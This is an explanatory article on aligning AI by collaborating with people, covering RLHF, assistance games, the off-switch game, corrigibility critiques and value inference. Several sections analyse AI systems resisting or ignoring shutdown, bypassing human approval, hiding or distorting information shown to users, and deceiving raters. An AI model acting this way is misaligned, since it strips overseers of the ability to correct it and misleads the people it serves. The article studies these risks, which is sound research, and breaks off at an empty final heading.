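# Human-AI collaboration and co-creation as a route to value alignment

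## What it means to align AI by working with people

Value alignment means making an AI system act in line with what the people it affects want or judge to be right. Developers mostly attempt this before anyone uses the system, by writing rules for it or training it on examples of what people prefer. Another proposal is for the system to work alongside people and learn what they want as the work goes on. The argument for this approach starts from the fact that nobody can write down everything they care about, and that people discover some of it only partway through a job.

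Suppose a woman asks an AI system to help her write a speech for her father's seventieth birthday, and types "something warm, not too long". Her request leaves out nearly everything. Some of the missing details don't matter to her, such as whether the speech opens with a greeting or a story. She has firm views on others but hasn't mentioned them, such as that her parents' divorce is off limits. She hasn't yet decided whether to tease him, but she will know when she sees the joke on the page. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction between details that are open, unspoken and unformed. The distinction matters because each kind calls for a different response from the system. It can choose any sensible opening, and it can learn about the divorce by asking, but a question about teasing may get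 only "not sure".

The speech example also illustrates some technical terms. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. The number would be high for a speech that makes the woman's father laugh and very low for one that mentions the divorce. She could not write this rule out, but she applies it whenever she keeps or cuts a sentence. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, such as "write a draft if the request is clear, ask if a mistake would hurt". The system's *belief* is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible goals or states of the world. It might start at even odds between a teasing speech and a solemn one, then move to four to one in favor of solemn after she deletes two jokes.

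When she edits the draft and the system reworks her edit, they are practising *co-creation*, in which they take turns producing one piece of work, each changing what the other made. If her brothers are drafting toasts with their own assistants, and everyone is trying not to tell the same story, the party is a *mixed setting*, a task or community in which people and AI systems both act and affect each other.

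### Preferences gathered beforehand, or learned on the job

The best-known way of training on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing raters two answers and recording which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters will favour. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is thus an estimate of a reward function, and the adjusted language model is a policy.

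RLHF was itself a response to the difficulty of writing values down. A rater who cannot define a good speech can still pick the better of two speeches. Lambert traces the method's origin to goals that are hard to specify. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and it mostly shapes style and subtler preferences.

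In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) object to training models on human ratings. Raters can be fooled into approving an unhelpful answer, which gives the model an incentive to deceive. A model trained to earn a high rating for a single reply also has little reason to stay uncertain about the user's goal, hedge, or ask clarifying questions. They propose instead the assistance game, in which the person and the AI share one reward function that only the person knows at the start, so the AI does well only by serving the person's actual goal.

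The two approaches differ less in practice than in theory. A chat model trained with RLHF will still take the woman's corrections and rewrite the speech, and a system meant to learn during use must first be trained to do so. The difference is in what developers try to set in advance. With RLHF, they try to give the model a general idea of good answers, while with the other approach they try to give it a way of finding out what this person wants.

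In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to do the second of these for users who haven't yet worked out what they want. They had a language model play a user whose wants form a tree from vague to specific, where, for example, "an animal" leads to "a pet" and then to "a cat". The simulated user can state only the wants it has already discovered. It discovers the next one when the assistant names it in a question or shows it in a draft. It can also discover it after several near misses, much as people learn what they want by seeing what they don't. The assistant earns one point for each want it brings out and loses up to one point for a reply that is too long.

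The trained assistants improved discovery by around 10% and shortened conversations by about a third compared with the best alternatives. A rival model trained to favour clarifying questions did worse, because the simulated users couldn't answer them. That last result was nearly guaranteed, since Kim and colleagues had designed the users to be unable to answer open questions about wants they had not yet formed. Better evidence comes from their study of 75 crowdworkers, who did writing tasks without knowing which model they had. They were more satisfied and finished sooner with the new model.

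The simulation also rests on two assumptions that Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The first is that users' wants are already latent, so the assistant can uncover a preference but can't create one. Real people may arrive with no direction and form their wants from whatever the assistant shows them, which gives the assistant more influence over the result. The second is that users keep a want once they have discovered it, so the model leaves out people who change their minds, such as a woman who approves a joke on Tuesday and cuts it on Friday.

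### The HumanE AI programme

In Europe, the idea of AI that works with people became a funded research programme called HumanE AI. It started in March 2019 to prepare a bid for a ten-year "Flagship" grant of up to one billion euros. Three weeks into the project, the coordinators learned that there would be no money to compete for, according to the *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on CORDIS, the European Commission's public record of the research it funds. They turned to building a research community and writing its agenda.

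*HumanE AI Concept and Research Plan* (Crowley and Lukowicz, 2019), the agenda's central document, appeared that November. It called for systems whose learning, reasoning and planning people could "guide" and "enrich" with their own knowledge and point of view. These systems should report their progress and take in human input along the way, not just give an explanation at the end. People might give that input by demonstrating a task, answering a question such as "Should we explore this?" or explaining a mistake ("this is wrong because…"), or through their behaviour, voice and face.

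That last form provides far more information than a rating does. If a rater prefers one birthday speech to another, the system can't tell whether the reason was length, tone or a single bad joke. "This is wrong because Dad hates being teased about money" identifies the problem, and it applies to the next draft too. But the system needs a way to represent that reason. Crowley and Lukowicz therefore wanted representations that combine statements people can read and reason about with the statistical patterns a neural network learns, and they admitted that researchers had no agreed way to build them. Large language models have since made it easy to give a reason, since anyone can type the sentence and get a revised draft. There has been less progress on representing it. Ram and colleagues found that the systems in their review rarely store a user's intent in a form the user can inspect, revise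 and reuse, and almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm one.

The successor project, HumanE-AI-Net, ran from September 2020 to August 2024, according to Central European University's project record. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence led it, and CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* lists 59 other participants. Partners did most of the research in "micro-projects", in which two or more of them worked together for a few months towards a paper, a data set or a demonstration. In its first 18 months, the network began nearly 70 micro-projects and counted 82 publications, according to its report to the EU on CORDIS. It also added to its research agenda a framework for human-AI collaboration and the idea that people and machines might use narratives as a shared way to represent a situation.

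*HumanE AI Net towards a dynamic European network of AI research centers*, from ISIR, a robotics institute at Sorbonne University, describes a plan for a micro-project that bears directly on learning values from people. Its robot would adapt to each person's way of giving feedback. Some people speak up only when the robot does something wrong, while others reward it for getting things right. Silence means approval from the first group but may mean disapproval from the second, so a robot that interprets everyone the same way will misunderstand some of them. The researchers planned to compare their method with an optimal solution in numerical simulations.

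As the network came to an end, CORDIS's *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration* highlighted several practical tools: augmented reality glasses that show pancreatic surgeons where a tumour lies, finer analysis of air quality, tools against disinformation, and chatbots that help migrants with official forms. It also highlighted a yearly conference on hybrid human-artificial intelligence, which the network launched in 2022 with the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre. *HHAI 2024* (2024), the proceedings of the third meeting, reports 62 submissions to the main track, of which the organisers accepted 31.

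This is a respectable record for a research network, but it leaves the alignment proposal untested. The EU reporting contains no experiment comparing a system that learned people's values during shared work with one whose developers had fixed its aims beforehand, and no measurement of whether a system came to serve its users' values better over time. The tools can't stand in for such a test. With the surgical glasses, for example, surgeon and system collaborate towards a goal that everyone in the operating theatre already knows.

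### Partners, and a definition of alignment

Akata, Balliet and colleagues set out the terms for the neighbouring Dutch effort in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (2020). They define hybrid intelligence as combining human and machine intelligence to extend people's abilities instead of replacing them, and to reach goals that neither could reach alone. They call for systems that collaborate with people, adapt to them, behave responsibly and can explain themselves. They also want to go beyond the usual human in the loop, where a person must contribute to, approve or be able to stop what the system does. They want the relationship to be reciprocal, so that the machine also models the person and helps offset human failings such as confirmation bias and short-term thinking.

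Reciprocity makes alignment harder in one respect. If the woman keeps cutting every sentence that shows feeling, that may be her taste, or she may be nervous and regret the cuts on the day. The edits look the same in both cases, which doesn't matter if the system only follows them, but a system that is also supposed to counter her biases has to distinguish a value from a mistake.

Akata and colleagues argue that a system must keep learning in use, because teams, tasks and preferences change and developers cannot settle its abilities before release. But it may then learn something unsafe or unacceptable, so they also argue that it needs limits on how far it can adapt. Those limits cannot come from the learning they restrict, so even a strong version of the collaborative proposal keeps some values fixed in advance.

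In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) aim for an AI "thought partner" that meets three requirements. It should understand the person, including their goals, false beliefs and limited time. The person should be able to understand it. And both should share an understanding of the world that is accurate enough to work from. They doubted that more data and human feedback would reliably meet these requirements, and proposed building explicit models of the person and the task, with probabilities that the system updates as evidence comes in. Their doubts concerned the language models of 2024, which were much weaker than today's. Their argument for explicit models holds up better than those doubts, because users can check and dispute beliefs that a system states openly.

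If values come to light during the work, a developer can't certify alignment just once. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reach that view from the literature in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They examined 172 papers, 85 of them in full, and sorted what they found into six themes, including teamwork between people and AI agents. From these themes, they define value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents. Its purpose is to express abstract values and put them into practice in varied contexts, while managing the cognitive limits of both sides and the conflicting demands of different groups.

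That last condition covers people who never use the system, such as the father and his former wife, who also have a stake in the speech. But the definition synthesises how researchers write about the subject, and is not evidence that an ongoing process works better than a one-off one. One person coded the papers, the search stopped at November 2023, and the selection favoured papers that discuss how to define alignment and why it is difficult.

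### What the proposal depends on

Aligning AI by working with people can succeed only if three claims hold. The first is that interaction reveals values. A person's edits, answers, corrections and silences must show enough about what they care about, and the system must read them correctly. This fails if the person acts out of habit or haste. It also fails, in a way that is harder to notice, if the system's own drafts gave the person the preference it then detects.

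A second claim is that the system will use what it learns about what a person wants on that person's behalf. In the assistance game this is true by definition, because both players share one reward function. But a real system gets its aims from training, and it could equally use an accurate picture of the user to win approval for work the user would reject on a closer look.

The remaining claim is that people stay able to correct the system. They have to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to object, and have the time and authority to get it fixed. Crowley and Lukowicz wanted users to keep final control and people affected by a system's decisions to be able to contest those decisions. The proposal depends most on this ability when one of the other claims has failed, but a system that has misread someone, or that optimizes for their approval, may give them little sign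 that anything needs correcting.

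## Assistance games, where only the person knows the shared goal

The two players in an assistance game, a person and an AI system, share one reward function, so by assumption the system uses what it learns on the person's behalf. This assumption doesn't determine how the person communicates her goal, or whether the system will still let her stop it once it believes it knows the goal.

### The rules of the game

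In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning for alignment. In this older method, a system watches someone act and infers which reward function would explain the behaviour. The first problem is that a robot that copies the reward function of someone who wants coffee will want coffee itself, when it should want her to have some. The second is that a person who makes coffee as efficiently as she can while the robot watches is teaching it badly. She would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

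Their game has these parts:

- a set of world states, $S$;
- a set of actions for the person, $A^H$, and another for the robot, $A^R$;
- a transition rule, $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which gives the probability of each next state after both have acted;
- a set of possible reward parameters, $\Theta$, of which one, $\theta$, describes what this person wants;
- a reward function, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which both players share;
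- a prior, $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, which gives the probability of each starting state and goal, and which both players know;
- a discount factor, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, chance draws a state and a goal from the prior. The person sees the goal and the robot doesn't. In each round both see the current state, act at the same time, and then see what the other did. They earn the same reward, but the robot can't see how large it was, or it could read the goal off its score. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that makes their joint expected return as large as possible:

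$$V(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The average runs over all the goals the person might have had and over chance events in the world. The players teach and learn because they both get more reward when the robot knows the goal, even though nothing in the formula rewards teaching or learning itself.

### When the person is part of the scenery

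The game is simplest when the person follows a fixed rule that depends only on her goal and the state of the world, and ignores what the robot does or believes. To the robot she is then part of the environment, like an instrument that gives noisy readings of $\theta$. Its task becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: a problem in which one agent must act without seeing the whole state. Here the hidden part is her goal, and her actions are the evidence. After each one the robot updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

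$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

The last factor is the human model, the robot's prediction of what a person with goal $\theta$ would do.

The simplification fails once she chooses actions to influence what the robot believes. The meaning of her action and the robot's planned response then depend on each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues resolved this circularity by imagining a coordinator who sees what both players can see and gives each of them instructions. The person's might be "if you want soup, do this; if you want a sandwich, do that". This turns the game back into a POMDP, so the robot needs only the current state and its belief about $\theta$, not the whole history.

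Searching through every possible instruction is slow because there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ of them, which is more than a million with four actions and ten goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that avoids most of this computation. Since the person knows everything relevant, the algorithm can take each robot plan in turn and calculate her best reply to it without that search. On a small problem with three goals, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to about a tenth of a second. With four goals, the old method ran out of memory.

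### Why acting as if alone is bad teaching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person who does what is best for her at each moment can be a worse teacher than one who gives up a little reward to be clear. In their example, the person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot, on its own, makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

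Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that she likes staples slightly more. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes she is acting as if alone will then conclude that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is the better choice whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, while a person acting as if alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

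In the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, the clearest signal the person can give is to prepare nothing. She wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and she can't tell the robot which. On every turn, she and the robot each prepare one ingredient or none. They score 1 if they end up with the dish she wanted and 0 otherwise.

The robot starts with meat, which both dishes need. If she acts as if alone, she picks at random among the ingredients her dish needs: bread or meat for a sandwich, any of the three for soup. If she picks bread, a robot that began at even odds moves only to 60% for the sandwich. In the optimal solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting adds no food, but the robot can infer that she doesn't want soup because she would have prepared tomatoes, so it knows which dish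 she wants after one turn.

In simulations with more recipes, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while the pair in which the person acted as if alone failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues also simulated people who sometimes chose badly. With four recipes, pairs in which the person signalled succeeded more than 90% of the time, even when she made errors. Without signalling, pairs succeeded about 70% of the time with a rational person and about 40% with an error-prone one.

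These results come from simulated people whom the experimenters had programmed to signal. The evidence that real people do it is a pilot study that Malik and colleagues themselves call very preliminary. A pause also means "sandwich" only if both players have worked out the same code. If a cook stopped to answer the phone, the robot would misread the pause and bring more bread. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program the person, although computing the best pair of policies assumes that someone can program both players.

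### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), also by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, applies this reasoning to a person's decision to stop a machine. The robot has one possible action, worth $U$ to the person. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, bypassing her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

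Say the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If it defers to a person who never makes mistakes, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot that cares only about her reward will therefore leave the switch alone.

In general, the robot's incentive to defer is the value of deferring minus the value of its best alternative:

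$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U], 0\}$$

Here $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that she lets an action worth $U$ go ahead. In the example, $\Delta$ is 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person makes no mistakes, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot learns from her choice whether $U$ is above or below zero, so this is a case of the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something.

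The result depends on her choice being informative. Suppose she blocks a good action with probability $e$ and allows a bad one with the same probability. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − $e$) − 0.4 × 10 × $e$ = 6 − 10$e$, which beats acting only when $e$ is below 0.4. The robot's own plan is bad with probability 0.4, so the robot should defer only when she is less likely to make a mistake than it would be by going ahead. If she decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 1 and the robot does better to ignore her.

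Sometimes that is what anyone would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which had better not offer the toddler an off switch. They also looked at a more lifelike kind of error, in which the person slips mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

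where $\dot\pi^H$ measures how sharply her approval rises with the value of the action, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions track what is good for her. The second is what her corrections would cost if they came at random, like lightning strikes.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumptions that the robot's belief follows a bell curve and that human error follows a particular model. It shows that five statistics determine what the robot does, for any belief and any pattern of human error.

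Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested how uncertain the robot should be, and found that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. A robot more uncertain than that was more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Obedience and its price

In the model, disobedience is a merit when a robot stops deferring to an error-prone person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) follows the trade-off over many rounds, in each of which the person gives an order and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that treats each order as evidence of what the person wants and then takes the action that is best according to its estimate.

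If the learning robot's model of her is right and it weighs the evidence optimally, it does at least as well as the obedient robot in every round, on average. It will follow every order only if she never makes a mistake. If she does make mistakes, it obeys less as it learns more, until it follows only the orders that are right. The more error-prone she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by learning, but the longer it takes because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

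This changes when the robot's list of things she might care about is incomplete. Milli and colleagues simulated people whose preferences depended on ten features of each action, and hid some of them from the robot. It became less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. When the robot's model instead included extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more and still did better than one that always obeyed. The birthday speech illustrates why. An assistant whose model covers only length and humour will take an order to cut a short, funny line about the old family house as a mistake, while one whose model also includes painful subjects can make sense of the order.

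Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot obey its first ten orders regardless and check, for each one, whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would have led it to the same action. If they often would not, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, this check recovered much of the loss from missing features and caused no long-run loss when no features were missing. They concluded that robots should one day decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

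### When the system is wrong about what could be wanted

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) criticizes the same weakness much more strongly. CIRL is the original name for the assistance game, and a system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person and a risky one is worth 2 − 52$\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One system in ten has a programming error that replaces the minus sign with a plus, so it calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52$\theta$.

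Neither a working system nor the faulty one knows $\theta$. A working system treats the person's orders as evidence about it, but the faulty system calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, depending on $\theta$, and both values are higher than those of the alternatives. Nothing she could tell it about $\theta$ would change its choice, so an order to shut down has no effect. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers her average payoff by 2.5, which is more than she can gain from all the other cases together, so she would be better off without the system.

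The faulty system is uncertain, as the theory recommends, but about the wrong thing. The theorems about deference assume that the truth is among the possibilities the system considers and that its calculations are sound. Carey accepts that the theorems hold under those conditions, but replies that an off switch is meant for cases where those conditions fail.

Wiring the system to obey the shutdown order whatever it believes makes the game worth playing again, with an average value of 0.9. This works only while the system can't avoid situations in which the button is available. Carey also tried rewarding the system for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even working systems switch themselves off. If it exactly matches what the system would otherwise have earned, the system is indifferent to shutdown and will avoid the button for the slightest gain.

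The check that Milli and colleagues proposed partly solves the problem by catching missing features. Carey responds that a system protected against some errors still can't be corrected for the others. Considering a wide enough range of possible value functions would cover every error, but no computer can reason over all of them, so designers will use shortcuts, and each shortcut could introduce another mistake. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, still list both problems: such systems may ignore instructions if the person is less rational or if the prior is inaccurate. The second problem is more troubling because it prevents correction when the system needs it.

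### Fully updated deference

Even a system with no bugs has less reason to defer to the person as it learns. The figures below extend the earlier example, in which the action is worth +10 or −10, to a robot that is now more confident that the action is good.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Highest error rate at which deferring still pays |
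|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When the AI is 99% confident, asking a person who is wrong one time in fifty is no longer worthwhile. Asking a person who is never wrong isn't worthwhile either if it lowers the payoff by more than 0.1.

The Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turns this into an objection to the whole approach. The hope was that an AI would let people switch it off because they know something about its true goal that it doesn't. But an AI that accepts this reasoning can serve the goal better by observing people to learn what they know, then pursuing the goal itself. If it can foresee that it will eventually learn everything it can, it also has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it can act on what it learns.

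Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of this, warning that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In their game, the switch is the robot's only source of information, and the game ends after a single decision, so the robot never uses what it learns. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly criticizes an earlier reworking of the problem because the robot does not learn the person's preferences. The paper recasts the problem as a game in which one player's move gives the other information.

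The article rejects some obvious repairs. If the AI believes human behaviour reveals nothing about its true goal, it can't learn from people, but it also has no reason to defer to them. If it believes some of its uncertainty can never be resolved, it will act on the average of the remaining possibilities, much as if it had a fixed goal.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell replied that the objection assumes an AI that is completely certain of something completely false, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. An AI with a broad prior, he argued, would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Even if the prior left out people's true values, but included something close enough to get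 them 99.9% of what they wanted, they would still do far better than on their own.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't need to be certain to stop asking. It stops when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, and it can predict that point in advance. Yudkowsky also expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on values far from human ones. A perfect rule would remove the need to correct the AI without making it correctable.

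According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. Carey's sign-error example shows that this is possible in principle, but not how likely it is in a well-built system or how far off the values would be. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky offered evidence on those questions.

But the point about deference holds even on Russell's assumptions. A fully informed system neither gains nor loses by asking a person who never makes mistakes. Real people do make mistakes, so the system expects a better result if it goes ahead without asking. This does no harm when the system is right, but a system that is confident and wrong will go ahead for the same reason. An assistance game therefore gives people a reliable off switch only while the system is still learning, and a designer who wants one after that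 has to add it by other means.

Astral Codex Ten reported MIRI's view that nobody knew how to put this kind of uncertainty into a modern AI. Russell replied that this was true only of systems built purely on deep learning. AssistanceZero, a later system, used neural networks to play a larger assistance game.

### When neither sees everything

The original off-switch game lets the person see everything the robot sees. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed that assumption and found that an assistant with the right goal may act without giving even a perfectly rational person the chance to switch it off.

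In one example, a woman wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth 5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks first, her best policy is to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old code without asking and checks with her only about new code.

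It would be natural to conclude that the person should have more information. Garber and colleagues give a second example in which that makes the assistant defer less. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, with these payoffs:

| Her version | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant's best policy is always to ask. She agrees on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, she can also approve type B on version 1.1. Always asking would then average 7/6, but the assistant does better by running type A without asking and checking with her only about type B, which averages 4/3. Her extra information therefore raises the payoff for both of them and halves how often the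 assistant consults her.

The trouble comes from each side knowing something the other doesn't. The assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving her more information or allowing more communication can make the assistant defer more often or less often. If it can send her its full observation, it can safely defer every time, but when communication is limited, allowing a single extra message can take it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

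Bypassing her earns her more here, but Garber and colleagues argue that it may still harm her, because the payoff in a model may leave out part of what she cares about, and then she would want the chance to refuse. Their model is simple, with a single decision and no penalty for asking, and they don't know how often such cases arise in practice.

An assistant can also affect what the person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, asked whether an assistant with exactly the right goal would ever hide something from the person. In their first example, the assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the person should not run the experiment, and gets 0.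 If the assistant turns logging on, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and averages 0.5. The assistant therefore turns logging on and reveals its own failures, whereas earlier research had found that RLHF can reward a system for hiding error messages.

Withholding information can be the assistant's best move when it knows something it has no other way to convey. Suppose a woman asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package, so that she can install one. The assistant can see which versions clash with her other software, and she can't, so it does best to delete those from the list. Each deletion, taken by itself, removes information. But if she knows that the assistant deletes exactly the versions that clash, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues proved that, in general, there is always at least one best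 solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole hides nothing from a person who knows it. A user who doesn't know the policy is worse off, because she can't tell that anything was deleted.

The assistant may also mislead her to learn what she likes. Suppose it will later choose computers for her and needs to learn whether she prefers machines built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors. Only the ordinary kind is available today. If the assistant makes one of these look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals her preference. This is a trick even if she knows the assistant's policy. It is useful only because she chooses whatever looks best to her without considering what the assistant might learn.

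Human error gives the assistant another reason to withhold information. Suppose one of two command options is better, by either 1 or 7 points, and the assistant can show the person the full manual or a short summary that says only which is better. If she makes more mistakes when the options seem close, she does slightly better with the summary, averaging about 3.93 points against 3.86 with the manual. The summary always leaves her expecting a difference of 4 points, while the manual sometimes shows her that the difference is only 1, and she then chooses carelessly.

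Most of these motives disappear if the person and the assistant can communicate freely with each other. Emmons and colleagues proved that, in this case, a rational person can take what she sees at face value and the assistant never needs to interfere. It could show the full list of versions and mark the ones that clash. The researchers doubt that this solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and will sometimes be misunderstood on either side.

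## Inferring what a person values from what they do

A system that infers people's goals from their behaviour starts by listing the goals a person might have. For each goal, it predicts how likely someone with that goal would be to take each available action. After observing what the person does, it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief towards the goals that made that action likely. The predictions come from the human model. If that model is wrong, the system can settle on the wrong goal even when it does everything else correctly.

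### What one choice reveals

Most researchers start from a human model known as noisy rationality. It assumes that people tend to choose what is best for them but sometimes slip, mostly when the options are close. The probability that a person with goal $\theta$ takes action $a$ is then

$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,V(a;\theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,V(a';\theta))}$$

where $V(a;\theta)$ is how much the action is worth to someone with that goal, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they almost always take the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derived the rule by assuming only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best one. The wider the margin, the lower $\beta$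 is.

Suppose a man walking home at night can take a long, well-lit route or a short, dark one. The system assigns a 50% probability that he values safety more and a 50% probability that he values speed more.

| What he prizes | Value of long route | Value of short route | Chance he takes the long route, $\beta$ = 1 | Chance he takes the long route, $\beta$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
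| Speed | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

He takes the long route. If the system assumes that $\beta$ is 1, its estimate of the probability that he prizes safety rises from 0.5 to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86. If it assumes that $\beta$ is 0.2, the estimate rises only to 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.40) = 0.58, because a man who chooses so carelessly could easily have taken the long route even if he didn't prize safety. Under that assumption, he would have to take the long route six times in a row for the estimate to reach 0.86.

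An error about $\beta$ can slow the learning down or prevent it altogether, however long the system watches. Suppose the man values speed but is careless, with a true $\beta$ of 0.2, and the system assumes 1. He takes the long route on 40% of nights. The system counts each long walk as strong evidence that he values safety, and each short walk as weaker evidence that he values speed. Over many nights the evidence almost cancels out, with a slight drift towards safety.

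### Corrections, comparisons and words

The same formula covers many other kinds of behaviour. Jeon and colleagues treat each one as a choice from a set of options, where every option stands for something the robot could do. The robot interprets a sentence or a shove by calculating the reward of the behaviour it calls for, because it can't calculate the reward of the sentence or shove itself.

| What the person does | What she could have done instead | What her choice stands for |
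|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two plans | Pick the other | The plan she picked |
| Demonstrates a task | Do it in any other way | The robot doing it her way |
| Pushes the robot's arm aside | Push it anywhere else | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Tells it "Do not go over the water" | Give any other instruction | Any of the paths that obey her, with equal chance |
| Switches the robot off | Leave it running | The robot stopping where it is and staying there |
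| Leaves her shoes lined up by the door | Leave them in any other state | The past actions that would have put them there |

Some of these choices reveal more than others. In one example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug. The person may care about keeping the robot off the rug, about dirt and about whether the robot reaches its destination. If she chooses between two paths that both reach the destination, the robot may learn that she wants it to avoid the rug, but it learns nothing about how much she cares about the destination. It learns about all three from a demonstration, because she could have led it somewhere else.

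The options a person passes over matter as much as the one she takes, and the robot often has to guess what they were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. For example, a robot might treat every minute in which nobody presses its off switch as a decision to leave it running. If the person was out of the room, the robot would wrongly infer that she approved of whatever it did.

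### When people teach on purpose

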